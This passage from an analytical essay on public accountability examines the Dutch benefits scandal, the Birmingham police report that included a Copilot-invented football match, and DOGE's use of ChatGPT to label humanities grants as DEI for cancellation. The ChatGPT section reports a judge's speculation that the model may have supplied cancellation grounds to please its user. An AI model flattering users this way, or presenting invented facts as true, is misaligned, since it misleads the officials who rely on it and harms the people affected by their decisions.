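Menno Snel, the junior finance minister in charge of benefits, resigned in December 2019. A year later, after questioning ministers and senior officials in public, a parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"). It concluded that the way the state had run the benefit violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. Within a month, Lodewijk Asscher, who had been social affairs minister from 2012 to 2017, gave up the leadership of the Labour Party, and the cabinet resigned the next day. In its response, the cabinet wrote of a "black page" in the history of Dutch government and a deep sense of shame, words that a later cabinet repeated in 2024.

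No official stood trial. The finance ministry reported the tax authority to prosecutors in May 2020 over possible extortion by officials and possible discrimination. In January 2021 the prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation because the tax authority, as part of the State, is immune from prosecution, and because they saw no grounds for a case against individual officials.

The data protection authority could penalize only the body legally responsible for the data, which was the minister of finance. It fined the minister €2.75 million for the use of nationality (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2021) and another €3.7 million in April 2022 for the tax authority's blacklist of suspected fraudsters. Since fines go to the treasury, one part of the State was paying another. The findings mattered more than the fines because they established facts that the tax authority had denied. In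 July 2017 the tax authority had told the data protection authority that nationality was not a criterion for selecting applicants for extra checks. The department's director withdrew that assurance in April 2019.

Compensation has taken much longer. About 69,000 people applied by the deadline at the end of 2023. By February 2026 the government had assessed every recognised victim's case and repaid the benefit it had wrongly reclaimed, according to Rijksoverheid's *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (2026). About 7,400 victims had objected to their assessment. Each victim receives at least €30,000. The average is just over €40,000, according to Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026). Parents who lost more, such as a house or a job, can claim for additional damage. About 19,000 had done so by March 2026, and 3,300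 had received compensation. One committee would have needed another 15 years to clear its queue of 9,000 parents, so the government asked them to choose a faster route.

The latest progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026), describes the newest of these routes, which is online, as speeding up. But the government may miss its target of making every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027. Four in five parents choose a route run by a foundation, where they first tell their story. That route completes about 300 claims a month and needs to reach at least 675, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in*.

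Some claims fall outside these schemes. A court in The Hague found the State liable to three children of one affected mother but treated the family as an exceptional case, according to *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat* on the opinion site De Dagelijkse Standaard. In December 2024 the government still had not decided whether to compensate people solely because the model had selected them. Most of those selections concerned housing benefit.

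### Whether the resignation was enough

The resignation counts as accountability under Bovens's definition because ministers had to explain themselves to parliament, a committee passed judgement, and the cabinet lost office. The Dutch constitution makes ministers answerable to parliament for their departments, so parliament could hold them to account without proof of which official had caused which loss. The affair also ended careers, including those of Snel and Asscher. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, reviewed the case in October 2021. It found serious failings in every branch of government but concluded that the country's checks had worked in the end.

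The political consequences were modest, though. The cabinet stayed on as caretaker, and an election was only two months away. Rutte's party won it, and in January 2022 he formed a new government with the same four parties. Voters are also a forum to which governments answer, and they knew about the scandal when they voted. But they were judging everything the government had done, so the result is weak evidence of what they thought about the scandal.

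The opposing view is that when everyone at the top resigned together, nobody had to examine what each person had done. *Blind voor mens en recht* provides the best evidence for it. Its foreword says that the committee mainly asked how the scandal could happen and paid less attention to who was to blame, even though everything followed from the choices of individuals. When members of parliament asked whether officials had used nationality deliberately, the Tweede Kamer committee replied that it had not investigated anyone's intentions. The timing also supports this view, because the cabinet resigned fifteen months before parliament learned that fraud investigators could receive the risk scores.

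Investigators examined some contributions. The 2020 committee questioned senior officials by name, and the data protection authority traced one indicator through the model's scorecards. These inquiries concentrated on leaders and institutions, though. The resignation settled who should answer for the policy, but a parent needed a separate inquiry to learn who had decided her case badly, and why.

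Such an inquiry would now be difficult. The department did not document the model's training before March 2016. It adopted the model's data protection assessment in March 2021, eight months after it permanently shut the model down. One employee deleted his database searches on applicants' nationality, citing privacy rules, so the data protection authority could not establish how often he had run them. When victims asked the 2024 committee why the government had picked them out, the committee wrote that it could not give exact answers in individual cases. The department says it cannot reconstruct the model's selections.

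## The ban on Maccabi Tel Aviv supporters in Birmingham

On 6 November 2025, Aston Villa played the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham with no Maccabi supporters in the ground. Three weeks earlier, a committee convened by the city council had advised Aston Villa not to give them tickets. After the advice drew heavy criticism, West Midlands Police wrote a report for the committee that mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham United. That match never took place, and the reference to it came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.

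The order of events does not fit the claim that an AI error got the supporters banned. Unlike the Dutch benefits department, which could not reconstruct its model's selections, the committee had recorded its meetings. Investigators could therefore compare what the police told the committee before and after it gave its advice.

### Who advised and who decided

The committee was a safety advisory group, a local forum where the council, the police, event organisers and other bodies discuss public safety at events. For sports grounds, it advises the council on the safety certificate a ground needs and any conditions to attach to it. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by the MPs who scrutinise policing, therefore says that responsibility for the ban ultimately rested with Birmingham City Council.

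The police assessed the risk and told the group which option they preferred. The group discussed it, and its chair wrote to Aston Villa's chief operating officer advising the club to cut Maccabi's ticket allocation to zero. Almost everyone involved called this the group's decision, although its formal role was to advise.

Simon Foster, the elected commissioner who oversees the force, told the MPs that "accountability and liability" lay with the group and that the police had not made the decision. Craig Guildford, then the chief constable, had told the home secretary much the same before the ban. The home secretary said she could not override the police's risk assessment because ministers must respect the force's operational independence. The group relied on the police as the experts on disorder. Each position is defensible, but together they leave an advisory body to answer for a ban that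 the police had recommended and the council had the authority to refuse.

Aston Villa supported convening the group for this match and asked it to bring the crucial meeting forward. Nobody from the club gave oral evidence to the MPs.

### How the police came to recommend a ban

The match was dangerous regardless of what Copilot produced. In early September the police received intelligence they rated as reliable that some local people were calling on others to "arm themselves" for the match. The police also remembered serious disorder by Legia Warsaw supporters in 2023. They still planned at first for Maccabi's supporters to attend, and one option was to keep them in a "bubble", apart from home supporters and local residents.

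The force changed its mind after studying the events in Amsterdam in November 2024, when Maccabi played Ajax. According to the Dutch police and two official Dutch accounts, some Maccabi supporters caused disorder, and some local people responded with antisemitic violence. West Midlands officers discussed these events with Dutch commanders in a video call on 1 October 2025 and read several Dutch reports.

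The best account of the next three weeks is *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026), a letter to the home secretary from Sir Andy Cooke, then the chief inspector of constabulary. It draws on about 200 documents, 20 interviews and recordings of the group's first two meetings.

On 7 October the silver commander, who was in charge of operational planning, briefed the group orally. Cooke judged the briefing broadly accurate, apart from a colleague's remark about how many Palestinian flags had been burned in Amsterdam. The Home Affairs Committee criticised officers for saying that Jewish community groups were among those worried about the match when the force had not yet consulted Birmingham's Jewish community. The force had spoken only to the Community Security Trust, a Jewish security charity, whose representative had warned that he did not speak for local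 people. He also thought that a ban would feel like an attack on Jews.

The next day the gold commander, who was in overall charge, wrote to the group's chair recommending a review of whether away supporters should attend. On 9 October the chair asked for a "slightly more clear rationale" for the force's preference, because the proposal had met with some challenge. The gold commander replied on 10 October with an exaggerated account of the Maccabi supporters' part in the Amsterdam violence, which mentioned people thrown into the river and well-organised disorder aimed at Muslim communities.

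The decisive meeting was on 16 October. Police again briefed the group orally, and according to Cooke they did not repeat the letter's false statements. The group decided to allocate no tickets to visiting supporters, and its chair wrote to the club later that day.

### The report of 24 October

The prime minister called the ban "the wrong decision" the same evening, and ministers pressed the police and the council to consider other options. The gold commander asked for another meeting, and the chair asked the force to set out its intelligence in a written report. The chair said the information had to be robust because the group would rely on the report for "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue".

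The silver commander's report for the meeting of 24 October contained far more material than the oral briefings. Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in it.

| What the police wrote | What the inspectorate found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi last played in the UK against West Ham, on 9 November 2023 | No such match took place |
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers in Amsterdam | Dutch commanders said 1,200; the force's own records said about 2,000 |
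| Over 200 of the travelling supporters had links to the Israeli armed forces | The force had run several sources together and stated the result as fact |
| Some 500–600 supporters apparently set out to target Muslim communities | Supporters targeted individuals, and there was no significant disorder outside the city centre |
| They tore down Palestinian flags | Dutch police knew of one flag pulled down; official reports recorded three incidents involving flags |
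| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | Dutch reports contained one allegation of an assault on one driver, as well as attacks on vehicles |
| They threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi supporter ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by a pro-Palestinian group |
| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer suffered hearing loss |

Someone from the force told the inspectors that the West Ham match came from a Copilot search and called it "an AI hallucination", meaning a false statement that a model presents as fact. Cooke did not connect the other seven errors with AI. The Home Affairs Committee had seen confidential evidence that some of the key claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query. It concluded that some of the questionable information in the letter of 10 October came from an AI search, but did not identify which claims.

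### What the AI error changed

The invented match cannot have caused the advice of 16 October, because the police did not mention it to the group until eight days later. Press reports have not made this sequence clear. According to Sky Sports' *Political pressure may have influenced decision to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans*, a review found that the hallucination "had helped police justify the move", which can be true only of the justification the police gave after the advice.

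The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), the police watchdog for England and Wales, has also been imprecise about the order of events. When it opened its investigation, the IOPC (2026) wrote that the briefings and intelligence report "underpinned the decision", and in August it applied the same word to the briefing of 24 October alone. The group had already advised the ban by 24 October, so the report could only have contributed to keeping it in place.

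The letter of 10 October is harder to dismiss because, if the MPs are right, it brought claims from an AI search to the group's chair six days before the ban. Yet the chair's message the day before the letter shows that the force already preferred to have no away supporters, and the police did not repeat the false claims to the group on 16 October. Cooke points out that the inaccuracies would still have been in the commanders' minds when they made their recommendation. The search may even have helped to form the force's preference if someone ran it before 8 October, but neither Cooke nor the committee dates the search.

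Cooke attributes the errors to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. The pattern of errors supports this explanation. Nearly all of them made the trouble in Amsterdam look worse or blamed more of it on Maccabi's supporters. The force's officers had studied Dutch reports that identified the person in the canal as a Maccabi supporter. The force's own records contradicted the figure of 5,000 officers, which Guildford later called a "professional assumption". Copilot may have supplied some of the false claims, but the officers accepted them even when they had a reliable source that contradicted them.

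The group might have advised a ban even if its evidence had been accurate. The recording of 16 October shows that members considered a range of factors, including the likelihood of protest. But the force had planned to admit the supporters until it looked into the events in Amsterdam, and a review by the UK Football Policing Unit, a national police body, treated the force's assessment of those events as the "tipping point". A fairer account of them might have kept the other options open. Cooke thought that an early promise of special funding could have stopped the force from ruling those options out.

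Politics may also have played a part. Two city councillors who had campaigned against the match sat on the group. One declared this at the first meeting. The other, Mumtaz Hussain, did not, though she withdrew from the meeting of 24 October. The MPs could neither show nor rule out that political pressure caused the ban.

The AI search was probably a minor influence on the ban, but it had a much greater effect on what happened afterwards. The invented match was easier to disprove than claims about how many supporters misbehaved in Amsterdam, because anyone can look up whether two clubs have played each other. The error led MPs to ask the chief constable whether his force had used AI, and his wrong answers caused a separate scandal.

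### Why the group did not catch the errors

Cooke and the Home Affairs Committee disagree about how much to expect of the group. Cooke said the force made its case so emphatically that members had "little or no option" but to accept it. The police had also sent more representatives, and more senior ones, to the meetings than usual. The MPs replied, in effect, that members could have challenged the police because the events in Amsterdam were on the public record. They thought the group accepted the recommendation on so little evidence that it had to ask for more afterwards.

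The group's chair pushed back once before the ban and once after it, but did so by asking the police for better reasons. The police responded with a longer and less accurate case. The group needed a source outside the force to test that case. It could have asked for the Dutch justice inspectorate's May 2025 report on the violence or contacted the Dutch police. The force was no more thorough. Cooke noted that it had apparently not spoken to police in places where Maccabi had played more recently.

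Members also had no way of knowing that AI was involved. They received a commander's report, which carried the authority of the police, and nothing in it showed that one sentence came from a search result. The force's internal checks should have caught the error, but not all of the material had passed through its intelligence unit, and the officer in charge of intelligence for the match had no part in preparing the report.

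To address this, the inspectorate's final report, published in September 2026, recommends that members of safety advisory groups declare where they have used AI and that a person always verify its output, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). It also recommends that chief constables put robust checks around any intelligence or risk assessment made with AI. West Midlands Police says it has barred AI from similar intelligence work.

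A duty to declare AI use would help an honest user's colleagues, but it relies on the person who ran the search to disclose it. According to the MPs, the use of Copilot in Birmingham was unauthorised, and nobody told the chief constable about it at first. Compulsory verification is the better safeguard, though it should cover more than AI output. A rule covering only the material Cooke traced to Copilot would have removed the West Ham match but left the other seven errors in the report.

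### The missing notes

There are good records of the group's meetings but not of the police work behind them. The West Midlands officer on the 1 October call took notes by hand, turned them into an email and then disposed of the notes. Nobody recorded the call, and the participants' accounts differ, so Cooke could not establish what the Dutch commanders had said.

This mattered because the force gave great weight to one remark from the call, that the Dutch police would never want Maccabi to play in Amsterdam again. The Dutch police confirmed the remark to the MPs but explained that they were referring to the clashes between supporters and local people, not only the supporters' behaviour. The original notes might have shown whether the West Midlands officer misunderstood the remark during the call or its meaning changed later as colleagues passed it on.

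Cooke also received no evidence that officers made notes on several key documents at the time. They wrote their records long afterwards. So the group's recordings can show that the police left the false claims out on 16 October, but not how those claims got into the letter of 10 October.

A log of the Copilot search would at least show when it was made, though the EU's logging duties may not apply to a general-purpose assistant. Investigators would need the force's own decision record, naming who checked each claim and what source they used, to learn why experienced officers believed Copilot's answer.

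### Who had to answer

The Home Affairs Committee does not normally examine individual police operations, but it wrote to the force in early November to ask why the ban was necessary. The force's reply left out the full risk assessment. The committee's chair, Dame Karen Bradley, later told the Commons that members were surprised by what the "simple request eventually exposed" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

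In evidence on 1 December, Guildford said that the West Ham match came from "social media scraping" and denied that it came from an AI search. On 6 January he told the MPs that the force did not use AI and that the match came from a Google search. He had also told the inspectorate that the force used no AI tools in preparing the report. On 12 January he wrote to the committee to correct this, saying that the match had come from Copilot and that he had found out while the force was responding to the inspectorate. He apologised and said that his earlier answer was based on advice and that he had honestly believed it.

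The committee accepted that nobody had told the chief constable before he gave evidence in January and that he had not misled it deliberately. But others in the force knew by then, and he had known since December that MPs were interested in the question. The committee criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity". The criticism is fair because his job includes answering for other people's work. He couldn't have known about every search, but he could have asked who wrote the sentence and where they found it.

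Guildford had retired by 19 January, before any disciplinary body had ruled on his conduct. The MPs thought his retirement was right because it allowed the force to start rebuilding trust.

Their report, published on 22 February, also criticised Foster and the Home Office. It said Foster had seemed to put defending the chief constable above holding him to account. The Home Office had known on 8 October that a ban was likely but failed to see how significant it was, and ministers intervened only once the ban was public. The MPs wanted the government to bar elected politicians from safety advisory groups and to consider a way to escalate the rare decisions with wider political consequences.

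The government responded on 29 April. It agreed to explore stronger guidance for safety advisory groups and criteria for designating matches as nationally significant, according to a published summary of the Home Affairs Committee's *4th Special Report* (2026), which contains the response. *Safety Advisory Groups (SAGs) update* (Crabb, 2026) lists the main changes in the rewritten guidance, including the role of chairs, an escalation process and the declaration of political interests. A councillor who declares an interest may still take part, so the last change falls short of what the MPs had asked for.

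In its final report, the inspectorate also calls for a national risk matrix with a threshold for referring an event to a regional or national level, according to Professional Security's *Inspectors flag up public safety concerns at events*. Such a threshold might have brought the Home Office in before 16 October, but the account of Amsterdam would not have been corrected unless someone at the higher level had checked it independently.

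Birmingham City Council commissioned an independent review of how its group works, including whether councillors should sit on it. The council's leader and two senior officials also answered questions from the MPs in January.

### Where the blame went

On 26 August 2026 the IOPC announced that it had notified five people that it was investigating their conduct. It has not decided whether the allegations give any of them a case to answer, and it stresses that a notice need not lead to disciplinary proceedings.

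Three of the five may have committed gross misconduct, the more serious category:

- Guildford may have had oversight of the report of 24 October and failed to ensure that others scrutinised it properly.
- A senior officer who took a lead role in compiling the report allegedly failed to ensure that it was accurate. The IOPC is also examining whether this officer mishandled sensitive intelligence in it.
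- A staff member who researched the match allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to help keep it out of the briefings.

The other two are senior officers under investigation for possible misconduct. One is alleged to have overseen the operation without enough diligence and to have lacked impartiality towards Maccabi's supporters. The investigation of the other concerns oversight of the report and a lack of balance in references to the supporters.

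So far, blame has mostly fallen on the people who controlled the evidence. Four of the five held senior posts, and they had more influence than anyone at the council over what the group heard. If Cooke is right that the police left the group little or no choice, that influence gave them much of the power that the council formally held.

The council had the legal authority to reject the group's advice, but it has faced only questions and criticism from MPs and a review that it set up itself. The IOPC investigates only the police, and no outside body with the power to impose consequences has examined the council's part. This is a weakness of the whole arrangement, because the MPs were right that the council bore the final responsibility.

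Closeness to the tool also seems to have mattered, since the staff member faces a more serious category of allegation than two of the senior officers who helped to run the operation. If the IOPC upheld only the allegation about AI searches, the staff member would look like a moral crumple zone, because a researcher does not decide what a commander tells a committee. But the allegation covers both using Copilot and doing nothing to keep false results out of the briefings. On Thompson's standard of negligence, anyone who takes facts from an AI search should expect some of them to be false, so this would be a real fault if the IOPC proved it, though a smaller one than presenting the claims to the group as police intelligence without checking them.

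The people the ban affected most have had a limited part in the response to it. The acting chief constable, Scott Green, has met members of the Jewish community to apologise for the damage to their relationship with the force, and Cooke interviewed one of their local representatives. The committee's witness list includes no Maccabi supporters.

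## The cancellation of US humanities grants with ChatGPT

In early April 2025, more than 1,400 scholars, research institutions and other recipients of US humanities grants learned that the federal government had cancelled their funding. The notices carried the name of Michael McDonald, acting chair of the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), which had awarded the grants. But the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a body President Trump had set up within his executive office to cut spending, had written and sent them. McDonald did not know that a DOGE staff member had used ChatGPT to find reasons for cancelling grants.

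The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), the Authors Guild, two other scholarly associations and several grantees sued. On 7 May 2026, federal judge Colleen McMahon ruled in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* that the cancellations were unconstitutional and that DOGE had no authority to make them. Officials had wanted mass cuts, so only part of the harm was unintended, and ChatGPT's contribution to the harm is easy to overstate.

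### How the endowment normally decides

A panel of expert reviewers first assesses each application to NEH. Staff then make a recommendation to the National Council on the Humanities, 26 private citizens whom the president appoints for their knowledge of the field. The chair makes the final decision, so everyone knows who decides even though many people contribute. By law, the chair normally can't approve or reject an application before hearing from the Council, but the Council's advice isn't binding. Adam Wolfson, a senior NEH official who later became acting chair, testified that chairs had followed the Council's advice more than 90 per cent of the time because they trusted peer review.

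NEH had rarely cancelled grants. Wolfson could recall only "a couple" of cancellations from his roughly two decades at the agency, and in those cases the grantee had broken the terms. He knew of none in which a new administration had cancelled a grant because it disliked the topic.

### The review of March 2025

On his first day in office, Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) or environmental justice, as far as the law allowed. In another order that day, he told them to stop funding "gender ideology". In February he told agencies to review their grants in consultation with DOGE, but left the decisions to the agency heads. NEH staff went through the awards made since January 2021 and rated each one's connection to these subjects as high, medium, low or "N/A".

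Two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met NEH's leaders on 12 March. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or judged humanities projects before. Fox had already searched grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal", "equality" and "melting pot", and sorted the results under the headings "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". On the day of the meeting, Cavanaugh sent McDonald a list of 1,295 grants from President Biden's term. He noted that about $322 million of the grant money remained and could "presumably be clawed back".

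Wolfson sent them the staff ratings the next day, which they used as a starting point. They read the short project descriptions in the spreadsheet, but not the applications or anything NEH's reviewers had written about them. Wolfson thought at first that they were looking for grants related to DEI, but they later made clear that they also meant to cut grants that didn't fit the new administration's priorities.

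### The question put to ChatGPT

Fox then turned to the grants that staff had rated N/A, which numbered 1,162 according to the American Council of Learned Societies' *Plaintiffs' Statement of Undisputed Material Facts* (2026), which gives the plaintiffs' version of events. He gave ChatGPT each grant's description and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to answer yes or no with a brief explanation, in under 120 characters. He did not define DEI, and the government admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term.

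The prompt's wording made a yes likely. Much of history and literature concerns a particular people or culture, and "at all" meant that even the slightest connection counted. The 120-character limit left room for only one short sentence of explanation. Because Fox asked only about grants in which NEH staff had found no connection, the exercise could add grants to the DEI list but not remove any.

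One grant paid for the use of specialised imaging to recover damaged ancient writings attributed to Moses. ChatGPT classified it as DEI because it would improve understanding of Jewish thought. Another grant supported a history of how the plastics industry persuaded American cities to rewrite their building codes. ChatGPT classified this as DEI too, with an explanation that mentioned only the industry's influence on municipal officials, followed by the tag "#DEI". A third project would have digitised medical books with movable paper flaps. ChatGPT classified it as promoting "inclusivity in digitization efforts". When lawyers showed McDonald that entry, he said it mischaracterised the grant.

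McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that the user wanted grounds for cancellation, and supplied them to please him. This is only a guess. Even a model with no tendency to flatter will give answers like these when asked whether something relates "at all" to an undefined idea.

Fox merged the answers with the staff ratings. The resulting spreadsheet marked 1,057 grants as DEI, according to the American Council of Learned Societies. It included every grant staff had flagged, so the distinction between high, medium and low ratings disappeared. The column for reasons contained either a note that NEH had identified DEI involvement or ChatGPT's answer, word for word, with nothing to indicate that a language model had written it.

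### How much depended on the answers

Grants seldom escaped cancellation when ChatGPT answered "no". The plaintiffs' statement describes about 400 further grants that neither NEH's staff nor ChatGPT had flagged. Fox and Cavanaugh presumed these were wasteful and marked each one for cancellation unless it suited the administration. If the 400 include every grant for which ChatGPT answered "no", it must have answered "yes" for about 760 of the 1,162, or roughly two in three.

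DOGE spared about 40 grants from the Biden years, mostly for archival projects such as the papers of George Washington, Thomas Jefferson and Albert Einstein. Even if all 40 came from the unflagged group, DOGE still cancelled about nine in ten grants in that group.

A grant lost any chance of being saved if ChatGPT answered "yes" when asked whether it related to DEI. According to the American Council of Learned Societies, McDonald and Wolfson could not ask to save any such grant. They could recommend saving other grants only if those concerned the American Revolution or if cancelling them "would not reflect well" on the administration. ChatGPT therefore mainly supplied reasons for cuts, most of which the team would have made anyway.

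The scale of the cuts was deliberate. McDonald testified that the aim was to "start afresh" with "a clean slate", and a more accurate model would not have changed that. Nobody examined which projects were on the list or what would happen to the people working on them. One cancelled grant supported a study of China's persecution of the Uyghurs, which the first Trump administration had condemned. Another paid for Holocaust education at Seton Hall, a Catholic university. McDonald testified that this grant had nothing to do with DEI and was not wasteful. DOGE's staff added it and other grants to the cancellation list shortly before the notices went out, so a ban on ChatGPT would probably not have protected it.

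The process also took no account of grantees who had arranged their working lives around the money. Elizabeth Kadetsky, who was writing a book about a 1962 temple theft, says NEH required her to take a year's leave from her university. She lost her grant four weeks before it was due to start on 1 May 2025. Lee Jasperse lost a fellowship at the Massachusetts Historical Society because it depended on $30,000 from NEH.

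### A signature without a decision

On 31 March Fox wrote to McDonald that "we're getting pressure from the top". He added that he would prefer McDonald to remain "on our side", but that McDonald should say if he was "no longer interested". Cavanaugh later testified that the White House had applied no such pressure, and that the message was a tactic to speed things up.

McDonald replied the next day that there was no justification for cancelling a project when the stated rationale made clear that it had no DEI component. But he also wrote that "as you've made clear, it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation.

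Fox sent most of the notices on 2 April from an email account outside NEH's official system. DOGE staff had typed McDonald's name at the bottom. The notices said that exceptional circumstances made the usual notification process impossible. They gave McDonald's address for urgent questions, but when lawyers later asked him why DOGE had kept certain grants and cancelled similar ones, he did not know. NEH's chief information officer told one grantee that DOGE had cancelled the award and that NEH staff "didn't realize it was happening".

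McDonald testified that he would not have considered AI an appropriate tool for choosing grants to cancel. Even without knowing about ChatGPT, he could see that some of the reasons given for cancelling grants were poor, and he objected to them. In Birmingham, by contrast, the false match looked like any other item of police intelligence. McDonald's objection had no effect because he had accepted that the decision was someone else's. His review also fails Medsker and Virmani's test of genuine human review because he did not know where the reasons came from, had little time and could not overrule DOGE's staff.

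The government argued in court that McDonald had made the final decisions, and he testified that he was "the final decider". McMahon held that the evidence allowed only the opposite conclusion, because DOGE had controlled the lists, overruled McDonald and sent the notices. In her account, his signature was "simply a fig leaf" and his only decision was to let DOGE use his name.

McDonald should answer for that one decision. He may not have been able to save the grants, since Fox's message suggests that the team would have gone ahead without him, and the president could presumably have replaced him. But he was the only person involved whom Congress had given authority over the grants. If he had withheld his name, the notices would have been visibly unauthorised, and grantees would have known from the start whom to challenge. Thompson allows compulsion as an excuse, but a few impatient emails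 from two people with no legal power over McDonald are weak evidence of it.

The arrangement could easily have made McDonald a moral crumple zone, since his name was on every notice and complaints went to his address. He avoided this because the lawsuit revealed who had done what.

### How the use of ChatGPT came to light

The evidence emerged through discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. The government first produced 27 documents and presented them as the complete record of the decision. They did not show who had chosen the grants, what criteria they had applied or that anyone had used AI. In December 2025 McMahon ruled that the record was incomplete and ordered the government to add to it. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents. These and the testimony of those involved revealed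 the keyword searches and the use of ChatGPT. McMahon found that the government had misrepresented the first set as complete and had not made a good-faith search.

Discovery changed the result on one important claim, that DOGE lacked authority. In July 2025, before discovery began, McMahon suspended the cancellations on free speech grounds but found that the plaintiffs had not shown they were likely to prove the claim about authority. Ten months later, with the emails and depositions available, she ruled for them on both claims.

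Fox's spreadsheet held each project description and ChatGPT's answer in the same row, so the plaintiffs could compare each project with the reason for cancelling it. This record existed because Fox happened to work in a spreadsheet, not because of a logging rule. If he had typed his questions into a chat window and marked the results by hand, the plaintiffs might never have been able to match answers to grants.

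The plaintiffs learned from emails and sworn testimony that the pressure from the White House was invented and that Fox and Cavanaugh had overruled the acting chair. These were the most important facts, and even a perfect log of the ChatGPT session would not have contained them.

Discovery is, however, a slow and expensive substitute for keeping records. The first suit began on 1 May 2025, and the plaintiffs, who included four national associations, filed their statement of facts ten months later. William Goldstein, one of the individual plaintiffs, was waiting for a last payment of $10,000 for a biography of the playwright Larry Kramer, and financing such a case alone would have made little sense for him. Discovery also helps only people who know they have something to sue about, as the grantees did from their notices.

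In March 2026 the court allowed the scholarly groups to repost videos of the depositions online. According to Law360's *American Council of Learned Societies et al v. McDonald et al*, the judge allowed this because the videos concerned "public officials acting in their official capacities". Anyone could then watch the former DOGE staff explain how they had chosen which grants to cancel.

### Whose classification it was

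The government also argued that the classifications were ChatGPT's, but McMahon treated them as the government's own and at one point called them "DOGE's AI-generated classifications". Her account of the procedure supports this. Fox chose which grants to submit, wrote the question, left its key term undefined, copied the answers into the list and used the list to cancel grants. ChatGPT only produced text, which had consequences because officials acted on it and no one with authority over the grants had first checked it in a way that could change the result. The Canadian tribunal had taken a similar view when it refused to treat Air Canada's chatbot as a separate legal entity.

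Fox's testimony weakens the argument further. According to the American Council of Learned Societies, he believed that any grant about a particular ethnicity, culture, race, gender or religion was DEI. He defended ChatGPT's classification of a documentary about the Colfax massacre, in which a white mob killed Black people in Louisiana in 1873, on the grounds that the film focused on a specific race. Fox agreed with these answers when lawyers gave him time to think about them, so automation bias is at best a partial explanation of what went wrong. It would not have helped the government if he had disowned them, because it would then have cancelled grants for reasons that nobody in it believed.

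This matters most for the finding of discrimination. The Fifth Amendment to the US constitution limits how far the federal government may treat people differently on grounds such as race and sex. McMahon found that DOGE "blatantly used" such characteristics, according to ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026). The plaintiffs pointed out that the record showed no case of ChatGPT classifying a grant as DEI because it concerned white, male or heterosexual people. If an agency could attribute such a pattern to the model, it could discriminate freely by asking a vague question and not reading the answers.

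McMahon also found that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech and that DOGE had acted without legal authority. In a separate dispute over access to DOGE's records, the government's lawyers had told the Supreme Court that DOGE's role was "purely advisory" and that Congress had not created it. If so, DOGE could not lawfully have cancelled the grants. The government's case therefore depended on McDonald having made the decision, which his own email contradicted.

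DOGE took credit for the cuts in a May 2025 post on X, which the American Council of Learned Societies quotes. DOGE listed five grants on LGBTQ+ topics among those cancelled and claimed overall savings of $163 million.

### Questions the judge did not settle

McMahon did not decide whether careless use of AI is unlawful in itself. The plaintiffs had argued that cancelling grants en masse, without considering each one, was "arbitrary and capricious", a standard American courts apply to government agencies' decisions. She left this claim aside because they had already won on other grounds, and because recent Supreme Court orders had made it doubtful that her court could hear it. If the head of another agency asked ChatGPT which grants were poor value for money and signed the resulting list unread, grantees would find little help in this ruling, because the official would have the authority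 that DOGE lacked and the criterion would not be discriminatory on its face.

The plaintiffs sued Fox and Cavanaugh only in their official capacities, so the judgment is against the government and neither man has to pay anything. They had to explain themselves, which is part of accountability as Bovens defines it, but the consequences fell on the institution rather than on them. This was more useful to the grantees than personal liability would have been, since only the government could restore their funding, but it does less to discourage other officials from acting hastily.

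The court ordered NEH to reinstate the grants and barred the government from reallocating the more than $100 million involved, according to the law firm Feldesman's summary, *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants* (2026). But McMahon acknowledged that grantees might have to sue again to compel payment, this time in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract disputes with the government.

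By mid-June the agency was reinstating awards to comply with the order, according to NEH's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for Reinstated Awards* (2026). NEH (2026) asks grantees to return a form within 30 days and may close an award if it gets no reply by 30 November. Reinstatement can't restore the original timetable. Kadetsky's grant, for example, was due to end on 30 April 2026, a week before the ruling.

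The plaintiffs appealed McMahon's 2025 dismissal of their claims about NEH's closed offices and programmes. The appeal court was due to hear argument on 29 May 2026, according to ACLS's *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* (2026).

The May ruling is most open to challenge over which court should hear such cases. In emergency orders in 2025, the Supreme Court had indicated that some challenges to cancelled grants belonged in the Court of Federal Claims. McMahon reasoned that her case was different because the plaintiffs relied on the constitution and the limits of DOGE's power, and did not ask her to enforce a contract.

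The Supreme Court has since declined to hear a parallel case brought by researchers at the University of California. Its refusal leaves in force a preliminary order protecting their NEH and National Science Foundation grants, about $59 million of which remains unpaid, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants*. Mint's *Trump Rejected by Supreme Court in Bid to End 'DEI' Grants* reported that no justice publicly dissented. The refusal is encouraging for the grantees in McMahon's case, but it sets no precedent.

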